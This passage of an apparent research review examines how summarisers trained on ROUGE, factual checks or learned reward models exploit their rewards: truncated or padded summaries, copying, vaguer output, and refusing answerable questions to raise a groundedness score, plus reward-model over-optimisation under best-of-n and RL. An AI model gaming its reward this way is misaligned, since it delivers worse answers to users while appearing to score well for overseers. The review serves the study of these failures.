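The results show no sign of the 2017 collapse. The first two rows differ by a single episode on English, and the ROUGE-trained systems ended their summaries properly slightly more often. The comparison doesn't isolate the reward, though, because the ROUGE-trained entries average the predictions of several models, which can improve the output by itself. The reward also raised BART's ROUGE-1 by only about 0.2 points on the development data, compared with almost three in 2017, so the training may not have gone far enough to do damage.

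PEGASUS, a different pretrained model, did perform far worse when next-word prediction had too little weight in training. In *RewardsOfSum*, Parnell, Jauregi Unanue and Piccardi (2021) trained it with a ROUGE-L reward on nine datasets and tested several mixtures of the reward and next-word prediction on each. On the full CNN/Daily Mail training set, ROUGE-1 on the validation articles was 35.56 when next-word prediction had 90% of the weight, 24.36 at 50% and 3.50 at 10%.

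Unlike in 2017, when readability fell even though ROUGE rose, the score that training was supposed to raise also collapsed here. The sampling method may be responsible. Parnell and colleagues chose each word of a training sample as if all the preceding words had come from the reference. The reward therefore applied to text that the model would not have written by itself, and improving that text need not improve the model's own summaries.

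In their main experiments, they mostly kept next-word prediction at 90% and used variants of the method that reinforce only the better samples or compare several candidates. ROUGE-1 on CNN/Daily Mail then rose slightly, from 40.58 to between 40.84 and 40.88. The summaries they print, of an article about a football manager's contract, are written in ordinary complete sentences, but they did not collect human ratings. They found more new phrases after reinforcement learning, whereas Kryściński and colleagues had found fewer, so a ROUGE reward doesn't always increase copying.

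In *Reinforcement Replaces Supervision*, Nath, Bhattacharyya and Khadilkar (2023) obtained the largest ROUGE gains with a pretrained model. They trained BART to summarise a document in answer to a question, with 90% of the weight on a ROUGE-L reward. On their own test set of 250 questions, ROUGE-L rose from 26.40 to 39.08. Two annotators rated the fluency of 50 summaries per model from 0 to 4. One annotator's average rose from 3.08 to 3.34 and the other's from 3.12 to 3.30, whereas in 2017 ratings fell after a much smaller gain in ROUGE-L. The evaluation was small and covered a single training run, but it would probably have shown a drop as large as the one in 2017.

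Nath and colleagues noticed that the models trained on ROUGE still repeated words with the same stem, such as "percent" and "percentage", and attributed this to the reward, which gives credit for matching stems. Their example supports this explanation only weakly, since the summary from the model trained to predict the next word also contains "percentage percentage".

### Longer summaries

The effect that recurred most clearly was an increase in summary length. On the question-answering dataset that Nath and colleagues used for training, the average summary grew from 77 words to 234 after training on ROUGE-L. On their own test set it grew from 96 words to 234, about twice the 116-word average of the human-written references. The program could generate at most 256 tokens (words or pieces of words), so many summaries must have come close to the limit, as they had with the ROUGE-2 reward in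 2017.

ROUGE does not seem to have been the only cause. Nath and colleagues tried five other rewards, including one that measured only similarity of meaning and one that added BLEU to encourage concise summaries. All six reward-trained models averaged between 234 and 241 words on the first dataset. Nath and colleagues argue that including more relevant content raises similarity scores as well as ROUGE. The shared training and decoding methods could also have contributed, since such different rewards might be expected to produce somewhat different lengths.

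The extra length makes the ROUGE gains hard to interpret. Sun and colleagues had shown that F1 can rise with length alone, and the same is true of headlines. *Discrete Optimization for Unsupervised Sentence Summarization with Word-Level Extraction* (2020) scored a baseline that copies the first words of a sentence. F1 peaked at about 18 words, where ROUGE-1 was 4.2 points higher than for the usual eight-word baseline. A model can raise its score this way by learning to write more, without getting better at choosing what to include.

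Long summaries alone do not show that a model was trained on ROUGE. Liu and colleagues found that all the recent CNN/Daily Mail systems they analysed wrote longer summaries than the references, which averaged 55 words. One system's summaries were about 40% longer than another's, but the two systems had very similar ROUGE-1 scores. To attribute extra length to a reward, researchers need to compare the same model before and after training on that reward, as Nath and colleagues did.

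GRPO itself may also affect output length, because it divides an output's advantage by its number of words. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) tested the resulting length bias. With a related supervised method that uses the same division, models trained on both correct and incorrect answers wrote longer outputs than models trained only on correct ones. The experiments were not on summarisation, but GRPO uses the same division when training a summariser.

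Some recent summarisers have a length term in their training reward. *HAEPO* (2025) trained two small language models to summarise Reddit posts, using a reward that combines an F1 score, similarity of meaning and closeness to a target length. Human ratings of the two models averaged 4.4 and 4.3 with the paper's algorithm, and 3.9 and 4.0 with GRPO, which used the same reward. They averaged 3.5 and 3.7 with direct preference optimisation, which trains on pairs of better and worse outputs. The ratings do not measure readability separately from other qualities, or show how much the length term helped.

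Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *MMLDSum-LLM*, used GRPO to train models that summarise long documents with images. ROUGE makes up 15% of their reward, a length term makes up another 15%, and the rest measures coverage of keywords and agreement with the images. They added the length term because reinforcement learning tends to lengthen summaries. They attribute this to the keyword score, which a model can raise by mentioning minor names and terms.

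GRPO raised a seven-billion-parameter model's ROUGE-1 score from 41 to 49 points. Its summaries' average ratings from GPT-4o rose from 4.44 to 4.74 out of 5 for coherence and from 4.51 to 4.58 for conciseness. GPT-5's ratings were lower but also rose, from 3.87 to 4.10 for coherence and from 3.45 to 3.70 for conciseness. A modern model can therefore gain eight points of ROUGE-1 without its summaries becoming less coherent or more long-winded, as judged by two language models. Zhang and colleagues did not train a version on ROUGE alone, so the other parts of the reward may have prevented the faults seen in 2017.

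## Factual accuracy after training on ROUGE

To find out whether training a summariser on ROUGE makes its summaries less accurate, researchers have to check the same model before and after training. Many studies instead compare a model trained on ROUGE with one trained on a factual reward. The second model's summaries are usually more accurate, but this could be true even if training on ROUGE did no harm.

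Training on ROUGE could plausibly make summaries either more or less factually accurate. ROUGE can reward guesses that the article does not support, but on CNN/Daily Mail, where most of the references' words also occur in the articles, a model can raise its score by staying close to the source.

### Accuracy before and after training

The clearest sign of harm comes from BRIO, the summariser that had the highest ROUGE scores in Grusky's comparison. BRIO's training program generates several summaries of each article, ranks them by ROUGE, and teaches the model to give the higher-ranked ones a higher probability. This has the same goal as reinforcement learning with a ROUGE reward, though the method is different. In *Improving Factuality of Abstractive Summarization without Sacrificing Summary Quality*, Dixit, Wang and Chen (2023) compared BRIO with ordinary versions of the same pretrained models.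 They used two entailment checks: FactCC, where higher is better, and DAE, an error score where lower is better.

| Dataset | Model | ROUGE-L | FactCC | DAE error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN/Daily Mail | BART | 39.41 | 49.07 | 0.049 |
| CNN/Daily Mail | BRIO | 44.02 | 30.35 | 0.093 |
| XSum | PEGASUS | 39.26 | 24.33 | 0.426 |
| XSum | BRIO | 40.13 | 21.47 | 0.452 |

On CNN/Daily Mail, BRIO gained almost five points of ROUGE-L and lost almost 19 points on FactCC. Both scores moved in the same directions on XSum, but by much less. The FactCC drop on CNN/Daily Mail is large enough to be worrying, but some of it may come from more rewording rather than more errors, because entailment checks such as FactCC give higher scores to copied text.

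Pasunuru and Bansal (2018), in *Multi-Reward Reinforced Summarization with Saliency and Entailment*, found a slight change in the opposite direction. When they trained a version of the pointer-generator on CNN/Daily Mail with a mixed objective and a ROUGE-L reward, the average entailment score of its summary sentences rose from 27.2% to 28.2%. This score measures whether the reference summary entails the generated one, but they report a similar trend when using the article instead. Copying doesn't explain the gain, because the model used slightly more new phrases than before. But its ROUGE-L score rose by only 0.6 points, so this was a much milder test than BRIO's.

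In *What are the Desired Characteristics of Calibration Sets?* (2023), trained chemists marked the errors in machine-written abstracts of 25 chemistry papers. The abstracts came from three versions of a summariser for long documents. One had only ordinary training. The other two had further training, one to prefer candidate summaries that scored well on ROUGE and BERTScore, and the other to prefer faithful ones.

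| Training | Misrepresents the paper | Adds to the paper | Total errors per abstract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2.00 | 1.24 | 3.24 |
| ROUGE and BERTScore | 1.67 | 1.43 | 3.10 |
| Faithfulness | 1.10 | 0.81 | 1.90 |

Training on ROUGE and BERTScore barely changed the total. The small rise in unsupported additions fits the paper's suggestion that a model learns to imitate references that contain outside knowledge, but 25 papers are too few to be sure. The chemists also ranked the abstracts by relevance, putting the ROUGE-trained version first and the faithful version last.

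The evidence does not show that training on ROUGE generally makes summaries less accurate. BRIO's scores suggest that it can, but the chemists found about as many errors as before. The evidence is better for the weaker claim that it does not make summaries much more accurate.

### Question answering as a reward

*Answers Unite! Unsupervised Metrics for Reinforced Summarization Models* tested a reward based on how well a question-answering model can answer questions about an article from the summary alone. A program makes each question by removing a name from a sentence in the article, and the model tries to supply the missing name. One score measures how closely the model's answer matches the name, and another measures the probability that the model gives to the correct answer.

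The researchers trained one copy of a summariser on CNN/Daily Mail with a ROUGE-L reward, and other copies with rewards that combined ROUGE-L with the two question-answering scores. One combined reward weighted all three scores equally. Another used the weights that best predicted the human ratings from Paulus and colleagues' study. Three English speakers then rated the summaries of 50 articles for readability and relevance.

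| Training | ROUGE-L | Answer match | Answer probability | Readability | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next-word prediction | 37.44 | 14.91 | 40.12 | 7.07 | 5.82 |
| ROUGE-L | 41.60 | 13.64 | 37.90 | 2.14 | 5.48 |
| ROUGE-L and questions, equal weights | 38.33 | 16.06 | 41.01 | 5.94 | 6.34 |
| ROUGE-L and questions, fitted weights | 37.94 | 15.19 | 41.39 | 6.96 | 6.21 |
| Human-written reference | – | – | – | 7.27 | 7.40 |

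Training on ROUGE-L alone raised ROUGE-L by four points but lowered both question-answering scores. Training on the combined rewards raised all three scores, which is unsurprising because the models were trained on them. The raters also found these models' summaries more relevant than the starting model's.

The lower question-answering scores do not show that the ROUGE-trained model made more false statements, because a summary can also fail to answer a question by leaving something out or being unreadable. Readability fell from 7.07 to 2.14. The researchers noticed that the summaries often began sensibly and then became meaningless, but no one rated whether they were true. The runs with question answering also gave next-word prediction half of the total weight. If the ROUGE run used Paulus and colleagues' mixture, in which that share was 0.16%, the difference could explain part of the gap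 in readability.

### ROUGE compared with factual rewards

In *Improving Factuality of Abstractive Summarization via Contrastive Reward Learning*, Chern, Wang and colleagues (2023) used BRIO's method to train three copies of BART on CNN/Daily Mail and three of PEGASUS on XSum. The three copies of each model differed only in the metric used to rank the candidate summaries, which was ROUGE, DAE or BARTScore. BARTScore uses a language model to measure how probable a summary is given the article. An expert judged whether the article supported everything in each summary, for 100 CNN/Daily Mail articles and 200 XSum articles.

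| Dataset | Ranked by | ROUGE-1 | Fully supported | Coherence (1 to 5) | Relevance (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN/Daily Mail | ROUGE | 45.75 | 76% | 4.00 | 4.17 |
| CNN/Daily Mail | BARTScore | 41.07 | 99% | 4.05 | 3.96 |
| CNN/Daily Mail | DAE | 42.20 | 99% | 4.03 | 4.04 |
| XSum | ROUGE | 47.28 | 38% | 3.52 | 3.25 |
| XSum | BARTScore | 41.85 | 51% | 3.73 | 3.50 |
| XSum | DAE | 44.38 | 50% | 3.62 | 3.29 |

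The models trained on factual metrics made far fewer errors than those trained on ROUGE, with little or no loss of coherence and relevance. This is good evidence that ROUGE is the worse reward for accuracy. The comparison can't show that training on ROUGE made accuracy worse, because the expert did not judge the models as they were before this training. An error rate of 24% on CNN/Daily Mail is also not unusual, as Kryściński and colleagues had found factual errors in 30% of summaries by earlier abstractive models.

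Pasunuru and Bansal tried to address ROUGE's flaws with two further rewards. One weights each word by the probability that it would be part of the answer to a reading-comprehension question, so names and numbers count for more than "the". The other is the entailment score described above. They alternated the two rewards between batches, which avoids choosing a weight for each, and kept next-word prediction in the objective.

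Human judges compared the resulting summaries with the original pointer-generator's on 100 articles. They preferred the new model's summary for relevance in 55 cases and the old model's in 34. For readability, they preferred the new model's in 54 cases and the old model's in 33. The relevance criterion included correctness, along with important content and lack of repetition, so accuracy may have contributed to the relevance result. But the judges did not see summaries from the model trained on plain ROUGE, so the comparison cannot show whether the new rewards improved on it.

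Accuracy can also improve in one respect and worsen in another. In *Knowledge Graph-Augmented Abstractive Summarization with Semantic-Driven Cloze Reward* (2020), three people checked summaries of 100 New York Times articles. They found invented content in 9% of the summaries from a model trained on a ROUGE reward, compared with 21% of the human-written references. But 26% of the model's summaries gave facts without necessary context, and 22% wrongly dropped or replaced subjects, objects or clauses. A second model, which also had a question-answering reward, invented content in 23% of its summaries, but only 14% lacked necessary context and 9% had wrongly dropped or replaced parts. That model also had an extra component for tracking relations between people and things in the article, so the added reward may not explain the difference.

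### Rewarding support in the source

In *Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback*, Roit, Ferret and colleagues (2023) used a reward that did not depend on reference summaries. They trained an 11-billion-parameter model on XSum, rewarding summaries that an entailment model classified as entailed by the article. They tested both a strong and a weak KL penalty, and the version with the weak penalty also sampled more varied summaries during training. Three people judged each of 100 summaries per system and answered "no" for even a slight fault.

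| System | ROUGE-1 | Words | Supported by the article | Covers the main points | Concise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next-word prediction | 45.3 | 21.7 | 27% | 62% | 35% |
| Next-word prediction, unsupported references removed | 43.8 | 20.7 | 31% | 61% | 34% |
| Entailment reward, strong penalty | 44.8 | 20.1 | 39% | 71% | 45% |
| Entailment reward, weak penalty | 41.8 | 17.7 | 57% | 78% | 61% |
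| Human-written reference | – | – | 24% | 63% | 30% |

The entailment reward with the weak penalty doubled the share of supported summaries, and the raters also found more of the summaries concise and to the point. ROUGE-1 fell by 3.5 points, as one would expect on XSum, where a model that stops guessing unsupported details loses matches with the references. On a dataset of Reddit posts, where 94% of the starting model's summaries already passed the entailment check, the same method left ROUGE almost unchanged.

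The improvement came partly from giving less detail. Roit and colleagues examined 60 summaries whose entailment verdict had changed during training, nearly all from unsupported to supported. In 27 of them, the model had dropped a detail, such as the offence for which two people had been arrested. In 13, it had become vaguer, for example by writing that astronauts had "returned to Earth" rather than that they had landed in Florida.

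The entailment model also missed many errors, so training could not remove them. It accepted 95% of the summaries from the version with the weak penalty, but people accepted only 57%. Most of the remaining errors were small additions, such as a job title that was not in the article.

More recent work keeps ROUGE and adds a reward for faithfulness. In *Beyond Overlap Metrics*, Mei, Zuo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 models with GRPO to summarise the chat conversations in SAMSum. Their basic reward combined BERTScore, ROUGE and closeness to the reference summary's length. They then added a score from a language model that judged coverage of key information (40% of the score), understanding of what speakers implied (30%), faithfulness (20%) and conciseness (10%).

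Faithfulness was measured by splitting each summary into individual claims and having a separate model check each one against the conversation. Another model estimated how much people would like the summary.

| Training reward | Reasoning before writing | ROUGE-L | Faithfulness | Estimated preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | no | 45.86 | 0.67 | 0.44 |
| Basic and language-model score | no | 44.73 | 0.80 | 0.56 |
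| Basic | yes | 47.58 | 0.69 | 0.49 |
| Basic and language-model score | yes | 46.43 | 0.84 | 0.67 |
| Human-written reference | – | – | 0.75 | 0.50 |

The added score lowered ROUGE-L by about one point and raised measured faithfulness by 0.13 without reasoning and 0.15 with it. The reference summaries scored only 0.75, so either a quarter of their claims lack support or the checker marks some valid inferences as unsupported. If the checker does this, a model could raise its score by making fewer inferences.

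The experiment can't isolate the effect of ROUGE, because Mei and colleagues did not train a SAMSum model on ROUGE alone. Models also did all the judging. The paper's comparisons with GPT models are unusable because each of the six has the same ROUGE and BERTScore figures on SAMSum and on a Chinese dataset, which can't be right for both.

In *Optimising Factual Consistency in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple Imperfect Metrics*, Ye, Santos-Rodriguez and Simpson (2025) used two metrics because any single one is unreliable. They had a model write two similar summaries of each document and scored each one with SummaC and with a measure of how close its sentences are in meaning to the source's. They discarded the pairs on which the metrics disagreed, between 27% and 37% of the total, and used direct preference optimisation to train the model to prefer the higher-scoring summary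 in each remaining pair. The table gives the results on XSum. AlignScore measures factual consistency and was not used in training. The last column shows how often ChatGPT preferred the trained model's summary overall.

| Model | AlignScore before | AlignScore after | ROUGE-L before | ROUGE-L after | New summary preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART | 61.9 | 86.6 | 36.4 | 33.9 | 51% |
| GPT-J | 59.7 | 75.8 | 25.0 | 22.3 | 44% |
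| Llama 3.2 | 86.1 | 88.7 | 19.2 | 18.3 | 42% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (small version) | 82.5 | 83.2 | 14.8 | 14.0 | 39% |

AlignScore rose and ROUGE-L fell for every model, both here and on Reddit posts. BART, by far the smallest of the four, matched Llama 3.2's original score. Using both metrics helped. On the Reddit posts, training the DeepSeek model on SummaC alone lowered AlignScore from 89.1 to 85.6 in one setting, while using both metrics and discarding cases where they disagreed raised it to 90.9.

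ChatGPT nevertheless preferred the original summaries in seven of the eight comparisons. Ye and colleagues concluded from its reasons that the new summaries omitted details to avoid errors. Roit and colleagues' raters liked shorter and vaguer summaries, so human readers may not share ChatGPT's preference for detail.

### How models exploit factual rewards

A reward for factual support does not require a summary to be useful, so a model can raise it by becoming vaguer, writing less or copying. For example, an article reporting that a court rejected an appeal on Monday also supports the sentence "the court made a ruling", from which a reader learns almost nothing. In Roit and colleagues' experiments, a 220-million-parameter model trained with such a reward cut its summaries to half the length of the references, while larger models with the same settings changed theirs only slightly.

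Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *Copying Is Not Grounding*, studied these exploits in detail. Their models answered questions from retrieved passages, a task close to summarisation, and the reward was the share of an answer's sentences that the passages supported. Let ρ be the share of sentences that the model copies, and let s_c and s_a be the shares of copied and self-written sentences that pass the check. The reward is then

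$$R = s_a + \rho\,(s_c - s_a)$$

Copied sentences nearly always pass, so their pass rate, s_c, is higher than the pass rate of self-written sentences, s_a, and the reward rises with the share of sentences copied, ρ. If 95% of copied sentences and 80% of self-written ones pass, a model that copies 40% of its sentences receives a reward of 0.86. It can raise that to 0.95 by copying every sentence, without becoming any more accurate at writing its own.

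Pham and colleagues trained a nine-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model on this reward with GRPO. They also tried adding a KL penalty or a penalty for copying. All values in the table are percentages except length. A sentence is empty if the question alone supports it, such as "The song was released" in answer to a question about a song.

| Training | Reward | Text copied | Words per answer | Empty sentences | Refusals | Correct answers included |
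|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.1 | 38.8 | 74 | 21.5 | 6.1 | 45.5 |
| GRPO | 98.9 | 72.8 | 14 | 18.1 | 0.0 | 27.6 |
| GRPO with KL penalty | 92.3 | 39.2 | 60 | 28.5 | 14.7 | 41.8 |
| GRPO with copying penalty | 92.0 | 11.8 | 37 | 67.4 | 64.5 | 20.2 |

Plain GRPO achieved a nearly perfect reward with answers of 14 words, most of them copied. Each penalty prevented the rise in copying but led to other exploits. With the KL penalty, the model refused more than twice as many questions as before, and with the copying penalty it refused almost two-thirds of them.

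GRPO contributes to the problem by giving every sentence in an answer the same advantage, so a copied sentence is rewarded for the good ones around it. Pham and colleagues instead scored each sentence separately, and gave credit only if the model had written it in its own words, it added something to the question, and the passages supported it. Across their models and datasets, this typically cut the error rate of self-written sentences by 38% and increased the number of supported ones by 46%. Two language models rated the resulting answers about equal to the untrained model's, and those from every other training method lower.

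Padding a summary can also raise its factuality score without making it more accurate. Ramprasad and Wallace (2024), in *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?*, found that adding sentences with no content could raise the scores from most metrics. With several metrics, adding a random sentence from the source to a false summary raised the score as much as correcting the error. They did not train a model on these metrics, but a model trained on them could learn to exploit the same weaknesses.

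A prompted GPT-4o-mini judge was misled much less often, though it sometimes relied on its own knowledge instead of the source. When the researchers altered a source to contradict well-known facts, the judge preferred a true but unsupported summary to a supported one about 3% of the time, compared with an error rate of 0.2% on unaltered sources.

Some of these exploits would lower a ROUGE score, so it is useful to combine ROUGE with a factual reward. For example, if the reference is "the court rejected the appeal on monday", the summary "the court made a ruling" scores only 0.33 on ROUGE-1. An entailment check should reject false summaries that score highly on ROUGE.

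Dixit and colleagues used FactCC to divide candidate summaries into faithful and unfaithful ones. For training examples, they then chose the faithful summaries with the highest ROUGE scores and the unfaithful ones with the lowest. On XSum, this raised the FactCC score from 24.3 to 30.5 and barely changed ROUGE-L, which went from 39.3 to 39.5. When they selected examples by FactCC alone, the FactCC score was slightly lower, at 29.8, and ROUGE-L fell to 38.3.

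## ROUGE and learned reward models under increasing optimisation

Besides factual checks, developers can replace ROUGE with a reward model, which learns from people's judgements of summaries and scores new ones. Like ROUGE, a reward model only approximates human judgement, so training can exploit its errors too. A fair comparison of the two has to show how the summaries change as optimisation raises each score.

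### A reward learned from human ratings

In *Better Rewards Yield Better Summaries*, Böhm, Gao and colleagues trained a reward model on existing ratings of 2,500 summaries. The ratings covered 500 CNN/Daily Mail articles, each with four machine summaries and the reference, and five crowd workers had rated each summary's overall quality. The reward model reads only the article and the summary. If it gives two summaries the scores r and r′, its estimate of the probability that people prefer the first is

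$$P = \frac{e^{r}}{e^{r} + e^{r'}}$$

Training adjusts the model so that these probabilities match the preferences implied by the ratings.

On summaries held out from training, the reward model's scores had a rank correlation of 0.51 with the ratings, compared with 0.29 for ROUGE-1. Böhm and colleagues counted a summary as good if it had a high average rating and was among the top two of the five summaries for its article. Of the summaries that the reward model ranked as good, 56% met this definition, compared with 39% for ROUGE-1.

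They then changed the reward in an existing summariser that uses reinforcement learning to choose sentences and a separate network to rewrite them. The original reward used ROUGE-L for each sentence and ROUGE-1 for the finished summary. Three people rated the resulting summaries of 20 articles on a scale of 1 to 3.

| Reward | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-L | Average rating | Articles on which it was rated higher | Summaries with redundant sentences |
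|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE | 40.9 | 38.5 | 1.75 | 3 | 6 |
| Learned from ratings | 39.2 | 37.5 | 2.20 | 15 | 2 |

The learned reward lowered ROUGE and raised the human ratings, and the difference in ratings is statistically significant despite the small sample. The new version also limited summaries to 1.2 times the length of the reference, but the original system's summaries were already about that long. Reinforcement learning did not update the rewriting network in either version. The experiment therefore tests the rewards only on content selection, and can't show whether the learned reward would have prevented the sentence fragments that Paulus and colleagues found.

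Each version was also trained to a single stopping point. A reward that looks better there could still fail under heavier optimisation.

### Best-of-n selection

Best-of-n sampling draws n outputs from a fixed model and keeps the one that scores highest. Raising n increases the amount of optimisation without any training.

Suppose a model writes "on monday the court rejected the appeal" 99% of the time and the truncated "the court rejected the appeal on" 1% of the time. Against the usual reference, the full sentence scores 0.71 on ROUGE-L and the truncated one 0.92. Best-of-n therefore returns the truncated sentence whenever it appears among the n samples, which happens with probability 1 − 0.99ⁿ.

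| n | Standard KL formula (nats) | Chance of returning the truncated sentence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1% |
| 4 | 0.64 | 4% |
| 16 | 1.84 | 15% |
| 64 | 3.17 | 47% |
| 256 | 4.55 | 92% |
| 2,048 | 6.63 | over 99.9% |

The middle column measures how far selection moves the outputs from the original model's, using the KL divergence. (A nat is the unit of KL when the logarithms are natural.) To derive the formula, rank the model's outputs by score and let u be the probability that a random output scores below a given one. For a single sample, every value of u between 0 and 1 is equally likely. The best of n samples has density nuⁿ⁻¹, because any of the n can be the winner and the other n − 1 must score lower. Its divergence from a single sample is

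$$D_{KL} = \int_0^1 n u^{n-1} \ln\left(n u^{n-1}\right) du = \ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

This derivation assumes that no two samples tie. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved that the formula, which many papers had treated as exact, is an upper bound. In the court example, selection can at most return the truncated sentence every time, so the divergence never exceeds ln 100, or 4.6 nats, however large n becomes.

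The bound is close when every output is very improbable. Beirami and colleagues' result guarantees that the formula is within 0.1 nats of the true value at n = 2,048 if no output has a probability above about one in 84 million. A short summary of a simple text might well be more probable than that, so 6.6 nats is best read as an upper limit.

### Selecting summaries of Reddit posts

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI used best-of-n to compare ROUGE with reward models. A 1.3-billion-parameter model generated up to 2,048 summaries of each Reddit post. It had been trained only to imitate the references, which were short summaries that the posters had added. The researchers selected the best summary by ROUGE or by one of three reward models: one with 6.7 billion parameters, one with 1.3 billion, and an earlier version of the smaller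 one trained on about three-quarters as much data. People then compared the selected summaries with the references.

Summary quality peaked sooner under ROUGE than under any of the reward models, and at a substantially lower level. All four scores were applied to outputs of the same model, and no training took place. The result therefore can't be due to a reinforcement-learning algorithm or a badly chosen mixture of losses, as some of the earlier failures might be.

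ROUGE had one advantage here because it is computed against the reference summary, which the reward models were not given. But a copy of the reference gets the highest possible ROUGE score, and a copy can only tie with the original when people compare the two. A reward model, however, can score a better summary above the reference.

ROUGE also predicted the labellers' choices poorly. When they compared two outputs of supervised models, ROUGE scored their preferred output higher about 57% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. For outputs of a model trained on human preferences, this fell to about 50%. The labellers also agreed less with one another on these outputs, so the drop is probably due in part to harder choices. The reward models still matched the labellers' choices in 62% of these comparisons.

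Stiennon and colleagues also tested the reward models on reference summaries made false by reversing the roles of the people involved. ROUGE-1 misses this kind of error, as in "the gunman tackled the teacher", because it only counts matching words. The reward models mostly detected it, with the smaller one choosing the original summary 93% of the time and the larger one 97%.

### Reward models also fail when pushed too far

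In the same study, Stiennon and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train models against an early reward model, varying the strength of the KL penalty. Light optimisation improved the summaries. With further optimisation, people preferred the summaries less than the reward model predicted, and eventually its scores became negatively correlated with human preference.

Some of the resulting text was no more readable than the fragments produced by training on ROUGE. One summary, of a post by someone who kept putting off taking up gymnastics, is a string of misspelt complaints that ends with a demand for a change of policy. So the collapse in readability that Paulus and colleagues reported in 2017 can also occur with rewards other than ROUGE.

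The larger reward model also favoured longer summaries more than people did. When labellers improved a summary with edits that made it shorter, the model preferred the edited version 62.6% of the time, compared with 76.4% for people. The models trained on human preferences wrote longer summaries than the references, which accounts for part of their success. After an adjustment for length, people still preferred the largest model's summaries to the references about 65% of the time.

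Mapping the whole rise and fall with human raters would be expensive, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a six-billion-parameter reward model in their place. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on pairs of outputs ranked by the large model. They then optimised outputs for the proxy's score and measured quality by the large model's score. The tasks were general instructions, not only summarisation.

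With d as the square root of the KL divergence, and quality measured as the gain over the starting model, two formulas fitted the results:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad R_{RL}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \ln d)$$

Here α sets the initial gain and β the rate at which over-optimisation erodes it. The constants differ between the two methods. For best-of-n, both varied with reward model size. For reinforcement learning, only β needed to vary, and a single value of α fitted every size. The best-of-n formula, fitted on data up to n = 1,000, correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats.

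The best-of-n formula peaks at d = α/(2β), where the gain is α²/(4β). If two scores have the same α but one has twice the β, its peak comes at half the distance and is half as high. ROUGE showed this pattern on the Reddit posts, where it peaked sooner and lower. Gao and colleagues did not test ROUGE, so the formula only suggests that ROUGE behaves like a poor reward model.

Larger proxies had a smaller β for best-of-n, and their quality peaked higher. More training data also helped, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely learned anything. Using a larger policy did not noticeably worsen over-optimisation.

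Reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-n for the same change in quality, so 6.6 nats represents a different amount of optimisation in each method. When Gao and colleagues plotted quality against the proxy's score, the two methods looked much more alike, though quality peaked somewhat higher with reinforcement learning. This supports using best-of-n as a low-compute guide to what a reward would do in training, but developers can't use it to choose the KL at which to stop.

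Over-optimisation also occurs in methods such as direct preference optimisation, which learn from preference pairs without a separate reward model. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues studied these methods in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024). They found that the reinforcement-learning formula also described how often GPT-4 preferred these models' outputs to human-written ones. Correcting for length changed the trade-off between KL and preference but did not remove the over-optimisation, and may have made it worse.

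### Why quality eventually falls

True quality need not peak and then fall as an imperfect score is optimised further. Gao and colleagues consider a proxy that equals true quality plus independent random noise. If both quality and noise are normally distributed, choosing outputs with higher scores always raises expected quality, but by less than the score rises. An output that scores s standard deviations above average is expected to be r × s standard deviations above average in quality, where r is the correlation between score and quality.

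Böhm and colleagues, for example, found Pearson correlations with human ratings of 0.30 for ROUGE-1 and 0.53 for their learned reward. On this model, a summary three standard deviations above average on ROUGE-1 would be about 0.9 standard deviations above average in quality, compared with 1.6 for a summary equally far above average on the learned reward. Noise of this kind could explain why selecting summaries by ROUGE improves quality less, but it can't explain a decline in quality.

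Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to outputs unlike those the reward model was trained on. They give the example of a reward model trained only on cases where longer answers are better, which keeps rewarding length even when extra words no longer help. ROUGE is not trained on data, but its correlation with quality can similarly break down on unusual summaries.

Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, worked out exactly which outputs matter. Let Q(u) be the average true quality of outputs at rank u, with 0 the lowest score and 1 the highest. The expected quality of the selected output is

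$$V(n) = \int_0^1 Q(u)\, n u^{n-1}\, du$$

As n grows, the weight nuⁿ⁻¹ concentrates near u = 1. At n = 64, nearly half of it lies in the top 1% of scores. Gui and colleagues proved that V can fall only if Q falls somewhere, that is, if some higher-ranked outputs are worse on average than lower-ranked ones. In the court example, the truncated sentence occupies exactly the top 1%. It would barely affect a correlation calculated over all outputs, but at n = 256 it is nearly always the output selected.

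The formula uses the ranks of the outputs, not their scores. Any reward could be compressed into the range from 0 to 1 without changing which output best-of-n selects. ROUGE's limited range therefore offers no protection here, although it rules out an infinite reward in training with a KL penalty.

Gui and colleagues then looked for this failure in 13 reward models on five kinds of task, with 32 responses to each prompt. The top-scoring eighth of responses were correct less often than average in only six of the 65 combinations of model and task, all in code generation. With one reward model, picking the highest-scoring of 32 programs instead of a random one lowered the share of correct programs by 16.5 percentage points.

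Moderate selection seems safe for most current reward models on tasks whose answers can be checked. However, none of the five tasks was summarisation, and choosing among 32 samples amounts to at most 2.5 nats, far less than in the Reddit experiment. Ordinary ranking accuracy predicted the failures about as well as the new measure of the top ranks. ROUGE's 57% agreement with labellers was therefore already a warning, even though it is an average over all kinds of summaries.

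*Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports the same problem in models that control robots. Increasing the number of candidate actions makes it more likely that the one chosen has a score that is too high. Instead of always taking the top-scoring candidate, the researchers tried choosing at random, with higher-scoring candidates more likely to be picked. With 75 candidates this gave modest improvements, but no single setting was best for both safety and task success under every type of error.

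### Moving the peak

One way to make a learned reward withstand more optimisation is to average the scores of several reward models, so that a bad output gets a high reward only if most of them score it too highly. According to earlier work cited in *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026), this reduces reward hacking without eliminating it.

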